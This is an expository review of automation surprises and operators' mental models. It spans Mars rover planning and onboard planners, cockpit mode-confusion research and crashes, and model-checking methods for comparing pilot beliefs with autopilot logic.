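# Automation Surprises and Operators' Mental Models of Autonomous Spacecraft

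## How spacecraft are operated, and what an onboard planner changes

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. The idea comes from research on airline cockpits, where pilots sit beside the automation and can usually take over from it. Spacecraft operators have a harder problem because they cannot see the spacecraft, its reports reach them minutes to days after the events they describe, and on some missions its software now chooses what to do next. Operators anticipate what the software will do by using a mental model, meaning their beliefs about how the system works. A surprise can reveal a gap in that model, but it can also mean that the software responded correctly to conditions nobody on the ground knew about.

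### One planning cycle of a Mars rover

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates two NASA rovers on Mars: Curiosity, which landed in 2012, and Perseverance, which landed in 2021. The team writes a plan, sends it, and finds out later how it went, rather than steering either rover live. Operators call the sending half of this work uplink and the receiving half, which includes analyzing the data received, downlink. The daily, or "tactical", work covers the next one to three sols (Martian days of about 24 hours and 40 minutes).

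A tactical cycle begins when data from the previous plan, called telemetry, reaches Earth, typically relayed by an orbiter. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, divide the telemetry of JPL missions into three types. A channel is a series of measurements of one quantity over time, such as a temperature or a memory state. An event record marks a single onboard event and includes a short text message about it. Data products are larger files, such as a snapshot of the spacecraft's memory. Software on the ground unpacks the telemetry and raises an alarm if, for example, a power level is too high or two activities overlapped when they never should.

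Engineers then compare the values they expected the spacecraft to report, called predicts, with the values it did report, called actuals. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) uses the JPL phrase "closing the U" for tracing returned telemetry back to the commands behind it. A conventional mission usually has one predict for each quantity. If the actuals match the predicts, the engineers can be confident that the plan ran as written.

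A drive that Perseverance attempted in 2022 shows what happens when they don't match. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* that the team planned a drive of about 200 metres for sol 548, but the rover covered only 20. A safety check stopped it because its wheels had slipped by 65.5% on a sandy ripple, above the plan's 60% limit. This puzzled the engineers, who expected less slip because the rover had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less. They raised the limit to 90% and tried again on sol 551, but a different check, on average slip, ended the drive. The rover got across on the third attempt, on sol 555, after the team had revised all the slip limits.

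Once the engineers know the rover's condition, scientists choose what to do next. NASA's account of a Perseverance planning day starts with a kickoff meeting and describes a "tactical documentarian", who records each decision so that the next day's team knows what happened and why. Ramaswamy, Kim and Davidoff (2021) describe hundreds of operators from different disciplines, with overlapping objectives, who must agree on a valid and safe plan within a fixed period. The operators place the chosen activities on a timeline and check it against flight rules, which are standing limits on what the spacecraft may do. On a conventional mission, engineers on the ground then turn the activities into command sequences, which are lists of commands that the spacecraft executes at fixed times or under fixed conditions. Perseverance's robotics team alone produces hundreds or thousands of commands for nearly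 every sol. The team validates the sequences, sends them to the spacecraft, and waits for the results.

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025) reports that this process averaged 6.5 hours on Perseverance by January 2025. Missions that do not touch a surface can plan much further ahead. The Cassini team settled the spacecraft's path around Saturn ten years before its main mission and drafted the commands two years before, then began updating each sequence about 20 weeks before it was due to run. A rover team can't plan this far ahead because it often has to wait for the rover to arrive and take pictures before choosing its next targets.

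### Light time and waiting for contact

Operators learn about events on a spacecraft after two delays. The first is the light-time delay, the time a radio signal takes to reach Earth, which is minutes from Mars and hours from Neptune. The second arises because contacts are infrequent. A spacecraft can report only when an antenna is available to receive its signal, and a rover that sends its data through an orbiter must wait until the orbiter passes overhead.

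For a Mars rover, waiting for contact usually causes more delay than the light time. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs a typical driving sol on Curiosity. The sol opens with a window for new commands and includes several relay passes. The most important is the one the team calls "decisional", whose data will reach Earth before the next planning shift starts. The people writing the next plan cannot see anything the rover does after that pass.

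The Curiosity team's working hours also limit what the rover can do. The team mostly works during the day in California, while the Martian day shifts relative to Earth time. When the decisional data arrives late in the evening, planning starts the next morning, after the rover has already begun another sol without new commands. The team has to plan that sol in advance, usually with activities that keep the rover in place, because after a drive they would lack the data they need to plan the following sol. Gaines and colleagues call these restricted sols and report that they make up 41% of Curiosity's mission. Weekends have a similar effect because they also require the team to plan several sols at once.

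### Four kinds of onboard decision-maker

Spacecraft can be out of contact with the ground for hours or days, so onboard software has to handle whatever the plan did not foresee. Four kinds of software do this, and they differ in how much of the plan they may change. For example, a rover might be scheduled to finish a drive at 13:00 and then photograph its new surroundings, but the drive takes fifteen minutes longer than predicted. Such overruns are common because the length of a drive depends on terrain, lighting and the route, which the rover often picks for itself. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance had covered more than 42 kilometres by December 2025, over 90% of it with autonomous driving.

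**A fixed sequence** has the least freedom. Curiosity's plans have a master sequence that starts each block of activity at a set time, with some spare time, or margin, built into each block. If the margin after the drive is twenty minutes, the drive finishes at 13:15, the rover sits idle for five minutes, and the photographs start at 13:20 as planned. With only ten minutes of margin, the sequence cuts the drive off at 13:10, runs a cleanup routine and takes the photographs on schedule from a place short of the goal. An operator can work out both outcomes before sending the plan. But planners who fear an overrun allow too much time and energy, and the excess is wasted. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites the Curiosity study's finding that activities underran by 28% on average.

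**An executive** carries out a plan by starting and stopping activities, and reports how they ended. It can adjust timing within the limits the plan allows. Perseverance's executive, called Plan Controller, checks about once a second whether the next activity can begin. In the example, it holds the photographs until the drive ends at 13:15. If the previous activity had finished early, Plan Controller could have started the next one early. It does not change the contents of the plan, although an activity that has waited too long loses its place in the schedule.

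**Fault protection** detects dangerous conditions and responds without waiting for the ground. A late drive is not dangerous in itself, so at 13:15 fault protection may do nothing. But if the extra driving has drained the battery below its limit, or the rover has tilted too far, fault protection intervenes regardless of the plan. Perseverance's software checks for dozens of possible drive faults eight times a second while the rover is moving, and a fault blocks further driving commands until a command clears it. In serious cases, fault protection puts a spacecraft into safe mode, a minimal state in which it stops its normal work, stays powered and in contact, and waits for instructions. A rover can safely stop and wait, but a spacecraft in the middle of a flyby keeps moving, and a slow response could lose the mission.

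A fault in telemetry can be routine, though. Perseverance's planners give every drive a cutoff time. If a drive reaches it, the software raises a fault to end the drive, and the command sequence later clears the fault. Verma and colleagues list this as the normal way for a long autonomous drive to end. An operator who did not know this would mistake a routine stop in the event record for a breakdown. Fault checks can also change from one plan to the next. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that its cameras could not track the rover's motion, and fault checks stopped drives on two sols. For the next drive the team replaced the check that had tripped with a looser one, so the rover's response to the same situation depended on which plan was running.

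An onboard planner has the most freedom. It decides which activities to run and when, using goals, priorities and constraints sent from Earth. On Perseverance, an activity that ends significantly late triggers a new schedule. The planner takes the remaining activities in order of priority, finds each one a slot within the time and energy limits, and does not revise earlier choices. After the late drive, it might keep the photographs, move another observation ahead of them, shorten the period when the rover shuts down to save power, and leave out an optional movie of dust devils. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of about 15 reschedules per sol, and the team on Earth does not see any of them as they happen.

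Perseverance has all four kinds, arranged in layers. Gaines (2025) explains in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* that the planner starts command sequences, as a master sequence would, and never operates the hardware directly. The same fault monitors that guard against human command errors run beneath it, and it has no control over communication windows. These restrictions limit the harm a bad schedule can do, but they don't make the schedule easier to predict. An engineer who sees that the photographs are missing still has to find out which layer was responsible.

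Few missions have given software this much freedom in flight, and much of the experience comes from a handful of systems. Voyager's fault protection flies on two probes that NASA launched in 1977, and it has to act alone because a radio signal now takes most of a day to reach them. Remote Agent, an experiment on NASA's Deep Space One probe in 1999, included an early version of the EUROPA planner, according to SpaceNews. AEGIS, targeting software that selects rocks for a rover's instruments to examine, has run on Opportunity, Curiosity and Perseverance. Perseverance's onboard planner has been in regular use since 5 October 2023.

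### What changes on the ground

A planner takes over part of the authority to command the spacecraft, and uplink changes first. Instead of writing a timed list of commands, the team describes what it wants and what it will accept. On Perseverance, the entries for each activity include a priority, an expected duration and power draw, the earliest and latest start, a cutoff time, and any other activity that has to finish first (JPL slides, 2025). Castano, Vaquero and colleagues go further in a study of an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, in which scientists may load the plan with more goals than the spacecraft can achieve. The scientists rank the goals, and the lowest-ranked may not be achieved.

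Downlink changes more. Analysts used to confirm that the spacecraft had carried out its sequence and was in good health. Now they must also find out what it did and why. In the Neptune study, a spacecraft mapping Triton might detect a plume and turn its instruments to it, or lose some mapping time because its camera reset. Each case produces different observations, all of which can satisfy the scientists' requests. Many possible outcomes replace the single predict, and a small difference in battery charge or temperature can lead the spacecraft to act very differently. An engineer can therefore learn much less from a mismatch between the actuals and the most likely predict than was possible on sol 548.

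A match can also mislead because, as Castano, Rossi and colleagues point out, a planner can hide a weakening part by working around it. If a battery delivers less energy than it should, the planner drops or moves a few activities and the spacecraft stays within its limits. With a fixed sequence, the shortfall would probably have shown up as a violated limit or an activity that stopped early. With a planner, the engineer has to look for it even when the sol went well.

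To explain a choice the onboard software made, analysts want the information it had at the time, such as the images an event detector examined or the full state of the spacecraft when the planner ran. Some of that information may never reach Earth, because poor communications, a main reason for flying a planner, also limit how much the spacecraft can send back. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues expect ground teams to fill the gaps with models of the spacecraft and its software, so any explanation will be partly inferred.

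How much of this a team faces depends on how much freedom it gives the planner. The Neptune mission exists only as a study, and operators tried its tools as mock-ups. Perseverance's planner is real but has less freedom. Waldram recounts that the mission told its scientists the software could change when their activities ran, but they would still control what each activity contained and the hours in which it could run.

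## Automation surprise and mode confusion in the cockpit

In the late 1980s Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher, studied pilots of the Boeing 757, an early "glass cockpit" airliner with computer screens in place of many dials and automation that could fly most of a route. He reported that pilots in such cockpits most often asked three questions about the automation: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods (1993) built on his surveys in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. Among the 757 pilots Wiener surveyed who had more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% said they did not understand all of its modes and features.

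Most of these questions concern the flight management system, the computers that steer an airliner along a planned route at planned altitudes and speeds. Pilots can type in a whole flight plan on a keyboard unit and let the system follow it, or dial a single target, such as a new altitude, into a separate panel. The Boeing 737-300 offers at least five ways to change altitude, and each behaves differently.

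### Four terms and how they come apart

A mode is a machine setting that determines how the machine responds to a given input or event. On one airliner that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots use the same display to enter a descent rate of 2,500 feet per minute or a descent angle of 2.5 degrees. The two entries look almost identical, and the active mode determines whether the aircraft treats an entry as a rate or an angle.

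A mode error is an input that suits one mode but is made while the machine is in another. Mode confusion means acting on a wrong belief about which mode the machine is in, or about what that mode does. Mode awareness is a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what the automation does, and a pilot who can't do both has lost it. An automation surprise is an action or inaction by the automation that the pilot didn't expect, whatever the pilot believed about the mode.

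Mode errors, false beliefs about the mode, and surprises often occur together, but each can occur alone. A pilot who knows that the display is set to descent rate may key in an angle out of habit and correct it before the aircraft responds. This is a mode error without a false belief or a surprise. Sarter and Woods use the term "mode error" more strictly, however, and would say that the pilot had briefly lost track of the mode.

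Mode confusion can stay hidden for a whole flight. In a simulator study by Sarter and Woods, six of 20 pilots believed they could leave the automatic approach mode by pressing its button a second time, which does not work. A pilot with this belief might brief a colleague on how to break off the approach, follow every mode change correctly on the way down, and land without needing to press the button again.

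A pilot can lose mode awareness without forming a false belief. After a long radio exchange, she may realise that she no longer knows which descent mode is active, and read the display before touching anything. Automation can also surprise a crew that has made no mistake. If a sensor breaks and the autopilot disconnects, the crew may be surprised even though they knew exactly which mode was active and what it did.

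### What pilots reported and what they knew

Wiener's ratings showed that the automation surprised pilots, but not when or how. Sarter and Woods therefore asked pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline to describe particular incidents. They sent out 887 questionnaires and got 135 back (15%). Of the 104 respondents with no earlier glass-cockpit experience, 72% agreed that the automation still surprised them, compared with 42% of the 19 with such experience. Of all respondents, 45% said there were modes and features they did not understand. Few pilots replied, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to, so the incidents they described are more useful than the percentages.

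Many incidents involved vertical navigation, a mode in which the computer calculates a descent path and follows it. Pilots filed 38 reports about its logic, often because they could not picture the path. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft reached the displayed point for starting its descent but flew on without descending, while its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet per minute to regain the computer's path. This set off an alert at air traffic control, and the aircraft accelerated to its speed limit.

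Another 28 reports described mode changes that no pilot had commanded. If a pilot sets too steep a rate of climb, for example, the system switches to a different climb mode to protect the airspeed, and the rate of climb can change sharply. A further 54 reports arose because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, and an entry that worked in one version failed in another.

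Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews train for the aircraft. The pilots learned the standard procedures quickly, but even in the last sessions many could not explain why a procedure worked.

The simulator study tested this understanding directly. Fourteen pilots with experience on the 737-300 and six who were finishing their training each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. During the flight, they faced events that Sarter and Woods had chosen from the earlier reports and answered questions about what the system would do. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any one routine task, such as changing the route. More than 14 had trouble with each of seven less routine tasks.

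One of these was an aborted takeoff. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward to takeoff thrust. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again. When asked how they would abort at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 pilots described pulling back the throttles, reversing thrust and braking, but did not mention the autothrottle. The other four said they would disconnect it, one of them because he thought it was standard procedure. The pilots only described this abort, and two thought they would hold the throttles back by hand, so some might have coped in a real one.

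When the radio beam that guides the final descent failed during the simulated flight, some pilots took several minutes to notice. They were looking at the right display, but the only sign of the failure there was that some symbols disappeared. Several pilots also entered a new target, forgot to activate a mode that would pursue it, and then wondered why the aircraft did nothing. The six trainees made this mistake nine times and the 14 experienced pilots twice. Sarter and Woods contrast the automation with a human colleague, who would understand that a new target is an instruction to go there.

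After the flight, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Such comments led Sarter and Woods to suspect that surveys understate the problem. Pilots can get by for years with a few familiar methods, and situations that would expose a gap in their knowledge rarely arise.

This evidence came from early glass cockpits with a similar approach to automation. Woods and Sarter (1997), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, studied the Airbus A320, whose automation has more autonomy and authority. They collected accounts of automation surprises from its pilots and asked how they monitored the system. They interpret surprises and lost mode awareness as symptoms of a mismatch between human and machine, which design changes could ease or worsen. Sarter and Woods (2000) later ran a full-mission simulation, published under the same title, and start from the same view that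 lost mode awareness is "not simply a pilot problem".

### Three conditions, and one crash without each of them

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) explains how automation surprises develop, using a term from *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997). The crew expects the automation to do something other than what it will actually do, either because of a mistaken input or because the system changed mode by itself. Crews seldom notice this mismatch on their displays. They usually discover it when the aircraft behaves oddly, for instance by flying through an altitude where it should have levelled off, and this may leave little time to recover. Spacecraft operators may learn of the mismatch only after the action is over.

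According to Woods and Sarter, the risk is greatest when three conditions meet:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding command.
- Its users have gaps in their mental model of how it works.
- It gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

All three were present when an A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. As Sarter and Woods reconstruct it, the aircraft had come within 200 feet of an altitude the pilot had selected earlier, so the automation had begun to capture it. The pilot then selected a lower altitude. During a capture, this input also activates open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the automation holds the airspeed by pitching the nose down. The mode also ignores altitude limits in the programmed route. The pilot probably did not realise that the capture had begun, and so did not expect or watch for a mode change.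 The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Suppose first that the automation had entered open descent only when the pilot deliberately selected that mode. The pilot selected a lower altitude just before the mode changed, but he never asked for open descent. Under the stricter design, his selection would have changed only the target altitude. The gap in his knowledge and the weak feedback would have remained, but they would not have caused this descent. However, removing every uncommanded change would also remove some that keep the aircraft out of danger, as when the 737 protects its airspeed in a climb. For an onboard planner like Perseverance's, this restriction would defeat the purpose, because nobody on Earth is in a position to command each change.

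If a distinctive sound had announced the mode change, the pilot would still have been surprised, but earlier, with more height and time to restore power. Preventing the surprise altogether would have required a display that showed in advance what selecting a lower altitude would do. Sarter and Woods suggest both signals through sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are already busy, and displays that project the automation's future behaviour. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), likewise calls for automation that keeps users informed of its mode and intent.

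Even if the pilot had known the rule about selecting a lower altitude during a capture, he could have predicted the change only if he had remembered the rule at the right moment and noticed that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the earlier target. Three of the 20 pilots in the simulator study could describe how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff but did not use that knowledge when they planned the abort. Not all pilots know such rules, either. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave airline pilots a similar puzzle, in which an aircraft keeps climbing because the pilot entered a lower altitude just as a capture began. Of the 89 pilots who received it, 49% gave consistently correct explanations.

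So a stricter design alone could have prevented the surprise at Bangalore, while knowledge would have helped only with adequate feedback. Woods and Sarter claim only that the potential for surprise is greatest when the three conditions occur together, and some surprises occur without all three. The 737 that flew past its descent point surprised its crew by continuing as before, and a broken sensor can surprise a crew that understands the system well.

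### How common and how serious surprises are

Automation surprises are common but rarely lead to accidents. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each has about three surprises a year. The median pilot in the sample flew 28 flights a month, so that is roughly one surprise every hundred flights.

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) analysed the same survey further. Of the 180 pilots who described their most recent surprise, 90% said it had not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and one reported damage. De Boer and Dekker estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years. They acknowledge that pilots chose whether to take part, which could have biased these rates.

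Some surprises were mild. One pilot had programmed a new approach after starting another, and the aircraft could then turn back towards the beginning of the new route. The pilot knew why this happens but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

Incident reports contain more serious cases, since crews tend to file them when something has gone wrong. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a US database of such reports for automation-related events on airline flights in 2012. They found 558, of which 234 described a surprise. In 64% of those, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Fifty-five percent occurred during arrival and approach, and only 13% in cruise. Wiener had called this pattern "clumsy automation," in which the system helps pilots most when they have little to do and demands the most of them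 when they are busy.

The two sources, which include only surprises that someone noticed, differ on who noticed them. In the Dutch survey, 89% of pilots said they had discovered the surprise themselves, and none credited air traffic control. In the US reports, controllers noticed the problem before the crew or at the same time in 20% of all cases, and in 69% of the cases where an aircraft had strayed off course. The difference is probably due to how the cases were collected. Pilots asked about their last surprise may recall a moment of puzzlement that no controller could see, while a deviation that a controller catches is a good reason to file a report.

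### Where the cause lies

Manufacturers have often blamed the pilot. Woods and Sarter report that designers told them the system "performed as designed", the crew behaved erratically, or some people have trouble with modern technology. They also quote a 1997 paper in which La Burthe blamed "clear misuse of automation" for crashes of "trouble free aircraft" and accused human factors specialists of opposing automation as such. Woods and Sarter answer that blaming either the human or the machine treats them as separate when they have to work together. The Bangalore crash supports this argument. The transition to open descent was part of the design, so manufacturers cannot defend the system by saying that the software performed as designed.

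Trippe and Mauro's figures show how the same events can support either side. They identified a trigger in 213 cases, and pilots' actions were involved in 66% of them. But 52% of those pilots were trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control, and another 20% were dealing with an equipment problem. Pilots' actions without such a prompt account for only about 18% of the 213 cases. Trippe and Mauro recommend better training, displays that show the predicted flight path, and fewer late changes by controllers.

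Parasuraman and Manzey offered a different explanation in 2010, based on the pilot's attention. They argued that people trust reliable automation too much and stop checking it. In 2016 Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed that crews fit what they see into their current understanding, and revise that understanding only when the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare the two explanations and concluded that it supports the second. They point out that 59% of pilots reported no loss of trust after a surprise, most discovered the surprise themselves, and few blamed it on too much trust.

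These tests have limits. The answers about trust are pilots' own judgements after the event, and pilots may best remember the surprises they resolved themselves. A larger problem is that the evidence about causes depends on how reported malfunctions are interpreted. Pilots named a system malfunction as a cause in 63% of the events, and De Boer and Dekker treat this as a sign that the pilots misunderstood the system, because certified aircraft equipment seldom fails. They may often be right, but Trippe and Mauro attributed 24% of their cases to the automation or another technical system, though they could rarely verify a reported malfunction.

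De Boer and Dekker also put excessive trust or complacency at 12%, which is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots named. Those 38 mentions are equivalent to 21% of the 180 events. They put lack of system knowledge at 19%, apparently as a share of events, so the survey gives little reason to rank one cause above the other when both are measured against events.

There is better evidence that the pilot's understanding matters and depends heavily on the design. Mauro and colleagues analysed answers from 178 pilots about five surprises. In the easiest case, an aircraft overshoots the radio beam that leads to the runway because it met the beam at too sharp an angle. A pilot flying by hand would face the same difficulty, and 83% explained it correctly. In the hardest case, vertical navigation misses a height limit because of calculations hidden from the pilot, and only 21% explained it. Neither flying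 experience nor the source of a pilot's training predicted who did well, which suggests that the gaps did not come mainly from personal failings or lack of practice.

Researchers propose different remedies. Mauro and colleagues doubt that the automation can become much simpler, because it has to fly in a complex environment. They want training to cover what each mode controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses them. Sarter and Woods also want better training, but they would reduce the number and complexity of modes where possible and make the automation's behaviour easier to see. They argue that weak feedback does lasting damage to a pilot's mental model, because people cannot correct a wrong belief if they never see evidence against it.

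Airlines have limited time to teach pilots about cockpit automation. One training manager told Woods and Sarter that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off". Learmount, reporting on a review by a US government human factors team, wrote that most pilots learn to handle the automation on the job and need about a year of airline flying to become competent. In 2013 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US government and industry group, concluded that training could be better but had been unable to eliminate errors with flight management systems, and that such complex systems also needed other remedies. One option is to compare a formal model of what the pilot believes with a model of what the machine does, to find likely confusions before anyone flies.

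## Comparing the operator's mental model with the machine

To compare what a pilot believes with what an autopilot does, an analyst has to describe both in the same form, usually as a state machine, which is a set of states and rules for how events move the system between them. A lamp with a push button has two states, on and off, and a press switches between them. If the lamp also turns itself off after an hour and its owner doesn't know this, a state machine of her mental model lacks that rule. If the analyst runs both machines on the same events, then an hour after the lamp is switched on, it is off but the owner's model still has it on.

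Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, makes this comparison by computer. A program starts both state machines in matching states and tries every possible order of events. If it reaches a state in which the two differ on something the operator must know, it stops and prints the events that led there. This technique, called model checking, needs a finite number of states, so the analyst leaves out detail. For example, to study what happens near a selected altitude, Rushby records only whether the aircraft is close to it, not its exact height. Test pilots in a simulator behave more like real pilots than any state machine does, but they can fly only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

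A useful mental model leaves things out, so some differences between it and the machine don't matter. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who published a similar method in 2002, begin with the operator's task and group together the machine states the operator does not need to tell apart. The two models may differ within a group, but they must place the machine in the same group. The method also flags changes the machine can make that are missing from the operator's model, and changes the operator expects that the machine will not make. Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* proposes a formal procedure for generating an interface and a user manual, rather than only checking existing ones.

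### Rushby's altitude-capture example

Rushby took his example from a NASA simulator study, reported by Palmer, in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour trips. One crew was flying level at 2,100 feet when air traffic control told it to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, the function that stops a climb at the selected altitude. He set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute, and at 4,000 feet he switched to a mode that holds airspeed instead of climb rate.

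Three seconds later, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling mode, which brings the aircraft smoothly to the selected altitude. The switch also disarmed altitude capture, because the levelling mode had taken over its function. A tenth of a second later, the captain raised the climb rate to about 4,000 feet per minute. This cancelled the levelling mode, and because altitude capture was already disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at the selected altitude. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." Altitude capture had armed and then disarmed, but the only sign that it had disarmed was a blank space on a display where "ALT" had been. The captain intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

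Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables, its current mode and whether capture is armed. His pilot's mental model has only one, whether the climb will stop at the selected altitude. The pilot believes that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot turns it off. The real aircraft will stop climbing at the selected altitude if capture is armed or the autopilot is in the levelling mode. Rushby's program checks after every event that this condition matches the pilot's belief. In a quarter of a second on a 1990s desktop computer, it found the following sequence, in which the two differ.

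| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Will the climb stop? | Does the pilot expect it to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

In the third row, the pilot's model omits the levelling mode but still gives the right answer. The omission causes trouble only after the next input.

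Leveson and Palmer had found this problem by examining the design by hand, and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude and holds it. When Rushby made that change, the program found a new disagreement. If the pilot pressed the altitude-hold button during the climb, the revised autopilot disarmed capture while the pilot still thought it was armed. Rushby changed the rule so that altitude hold only suspended capture. The program then found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling would expect the climb to continue, although the aircraft would still level off. After he made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, the program searched all seven reachable states and found no disagreement. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects, but they had not reported the altitude-hold problem.

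Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about whether capture is armed can flip at any moment. This produced many disagreements between the pilot's belief and the machine's state. He then added a light that is on whenever capture is armed and off otherwise, and had the pilot read it before every action. In the repaired design, this made the pilot's belief correct after each of her own actions, when she needs it to predict what will happen next.

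The result depends on the two descriptions. Rushby wrote both without checking them against a real MD-88 or pilot, and he says he has no idea whether his rules match the actual autopilot. His mental model is one a pilot could plausibly hold, and he uses it to look for flaws, not to prove that none exist. Apart from the simple forgetting he added, the method leaves out attention and memory, so it can miss cases where a pilot has a correct model but fails to recall it in time.

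### An illustration with a heater and a camera

The same comparison works for a spacecraft, as in this invented example. The solar panels supply 110 watts in sunlight and 80 in shade. The basic equipment uses 20 watts, the camera 30 and the heater 40. If the spare power falls below 10 watts, fault protection switches off the camera, which stays off until someone commands it back on. The operator believes that the heater command only turns on the heater. She needs to know whether the camera is on because her next plan uses it.

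| Before the event | Event | What the spacecraft does | What the operator expects | Agree about the camera? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight, heater off, camera on | Heater-on command | Heater on, camera on | Heater on, camera on | Yes |
| Sunlight, heater off, camera on | Enters shade | Heater off, camera on | Heater off, camera on | Yes |
| Shade, heater off, camera on | Heater-on command | Heater on, camera off | Heater on, camera on | **No** |
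| Sunlight, heater on, camera on | Enters shade | Heater on, camera off | Heater on, camera on | **No** |
| Shade, heater on, camera off | Heater-off command | Heater off, camera off | Heater off, camera on | **No** |

A search that starts in sunlight with the heater off reaches a disagreement after two events: the heater command and the move into shade, in either order. If the move into shade comes second, the camera turns off with no command immediately before it. The last row shows that the disagreement can continue after its cause is gone. The operator has turned the heater off and power is plentiful, so she has little reason to suspect that the camera is still off.

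A status light like Rushby's would help much less here. The pilot in his example reads the light immediately before acting, but the latest report the operator has that the camera is on may date from before the spacecraft entered the shade. She could still predict the outcome if she knew the power limit and when the shade would begin. Designers could instead make the spacecraft refuse the heater command when power is short, but then she might expect the instrument to be warm when it is cold.

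An operator who can't see the power level finds that the same command sometimes makes her lose the camera and sometimes does not. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes the same pattern in an airliner model that had two crashes, in 2018 and 2019. An electric motor adjusts the aircraft's tail to push the nose up or down, and several automatic systems can run it. If the autopilot is driving the nose down, the pilot can stop the motor by pulling back on the control column. If MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, is doing so, pulling back does not stop it. The designers could predict both cases, but the pilots might not know which system was running the motor, so they couldn't tell whether pulling back would work. The crew in the first crash did not know that MCAS existed. Barshi and colleagues compared the pilots' understanding with the machine's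 behavior after the crashes, but they argue that designers could make this comparison before an aircraft flies and then add a clear warning or better training.

### How mental models become too simple

Rushby had to guess what a pilot might believe. Denis Javaux, a work psychologist, tried to predict it from the machine's rules and how often pilots encounter each one. *Explaining Sarter & Woods’ Classical Results* (Javaux, 1998) lists 44 rules that govern when four of the Boeing 737's vertical modes arm, engage or disengage. The operations manual was sometimes incomplete or wrong, so Javaux also needed a maintenance manual, interviews and simulator sessions.

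He argues that pilots drop conditions that are almost always satisfied. On the 737, pressing the altitude-hold button makes the aircraft hold its current altitude, unless the autopilot is already following the radio beam down to the runway. Pilots use the button several times on a normal flight but rarely during that final descent, so they remember only that pressing it holds the altitude. When they do need it on the final descent, they press it repeatedly and nothing happens.

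Pilots also borrow rules from similar cases. In ordinary climb modes, the autopilot levels off as it nears the selected altitude. A go-around, in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away, looks much the same. But in the case Javaux describes, the autopilot levels off only if the selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began, and if the tail trim is suitable. Both conditions usually hold, and go-arounds are rare, so a pilot who applies the ordinary rule is nearly always right. If either condition fails, the aircraft climbs past the selected altitude.

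Javaux reports that these two tendencies, together with the difficulty of combining several rules into one plan and the design of the displays and controls, account for most or all of the problems that instructors and earlier studies had described. Instructors also confirmed some problems he had predicted before anyone reported them. The number of conditions a pilot has to check, a simpler measure, could not explain the gaps. However, he relied on instructors to estimate how often pilots met each condition and also drew on them for his account of what pilots got wrong, so their memory of a famous problem could have influenced both. He called the results preliminary, planned questionnaires and simulator experiments to test the predictions, and developed the account further in *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (2002).

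In *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000) combined this account with Rushby's search. They modelled an Airbus A320 in a steep descent, with the selected altitude set above the aircraft in case the crew had to abandon the landing. If the pilots extend the flaps too early, the maximum permitted speed drops below the aircraft's actual speed. To protect the aircraft, the automation switches to a mode that flies towards the selected altitude, so the aircraft starts to climb. Pilots rarely meet this mode change, so Crow and colleagues left it out of their simplified mental model, and the search found the resulting surprise. The surprise had already happened several times in airline service, and Airbus had redesigned the protection. The search found no problem in a model of the new design, so it identified a known problem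 but predicted no new ones.

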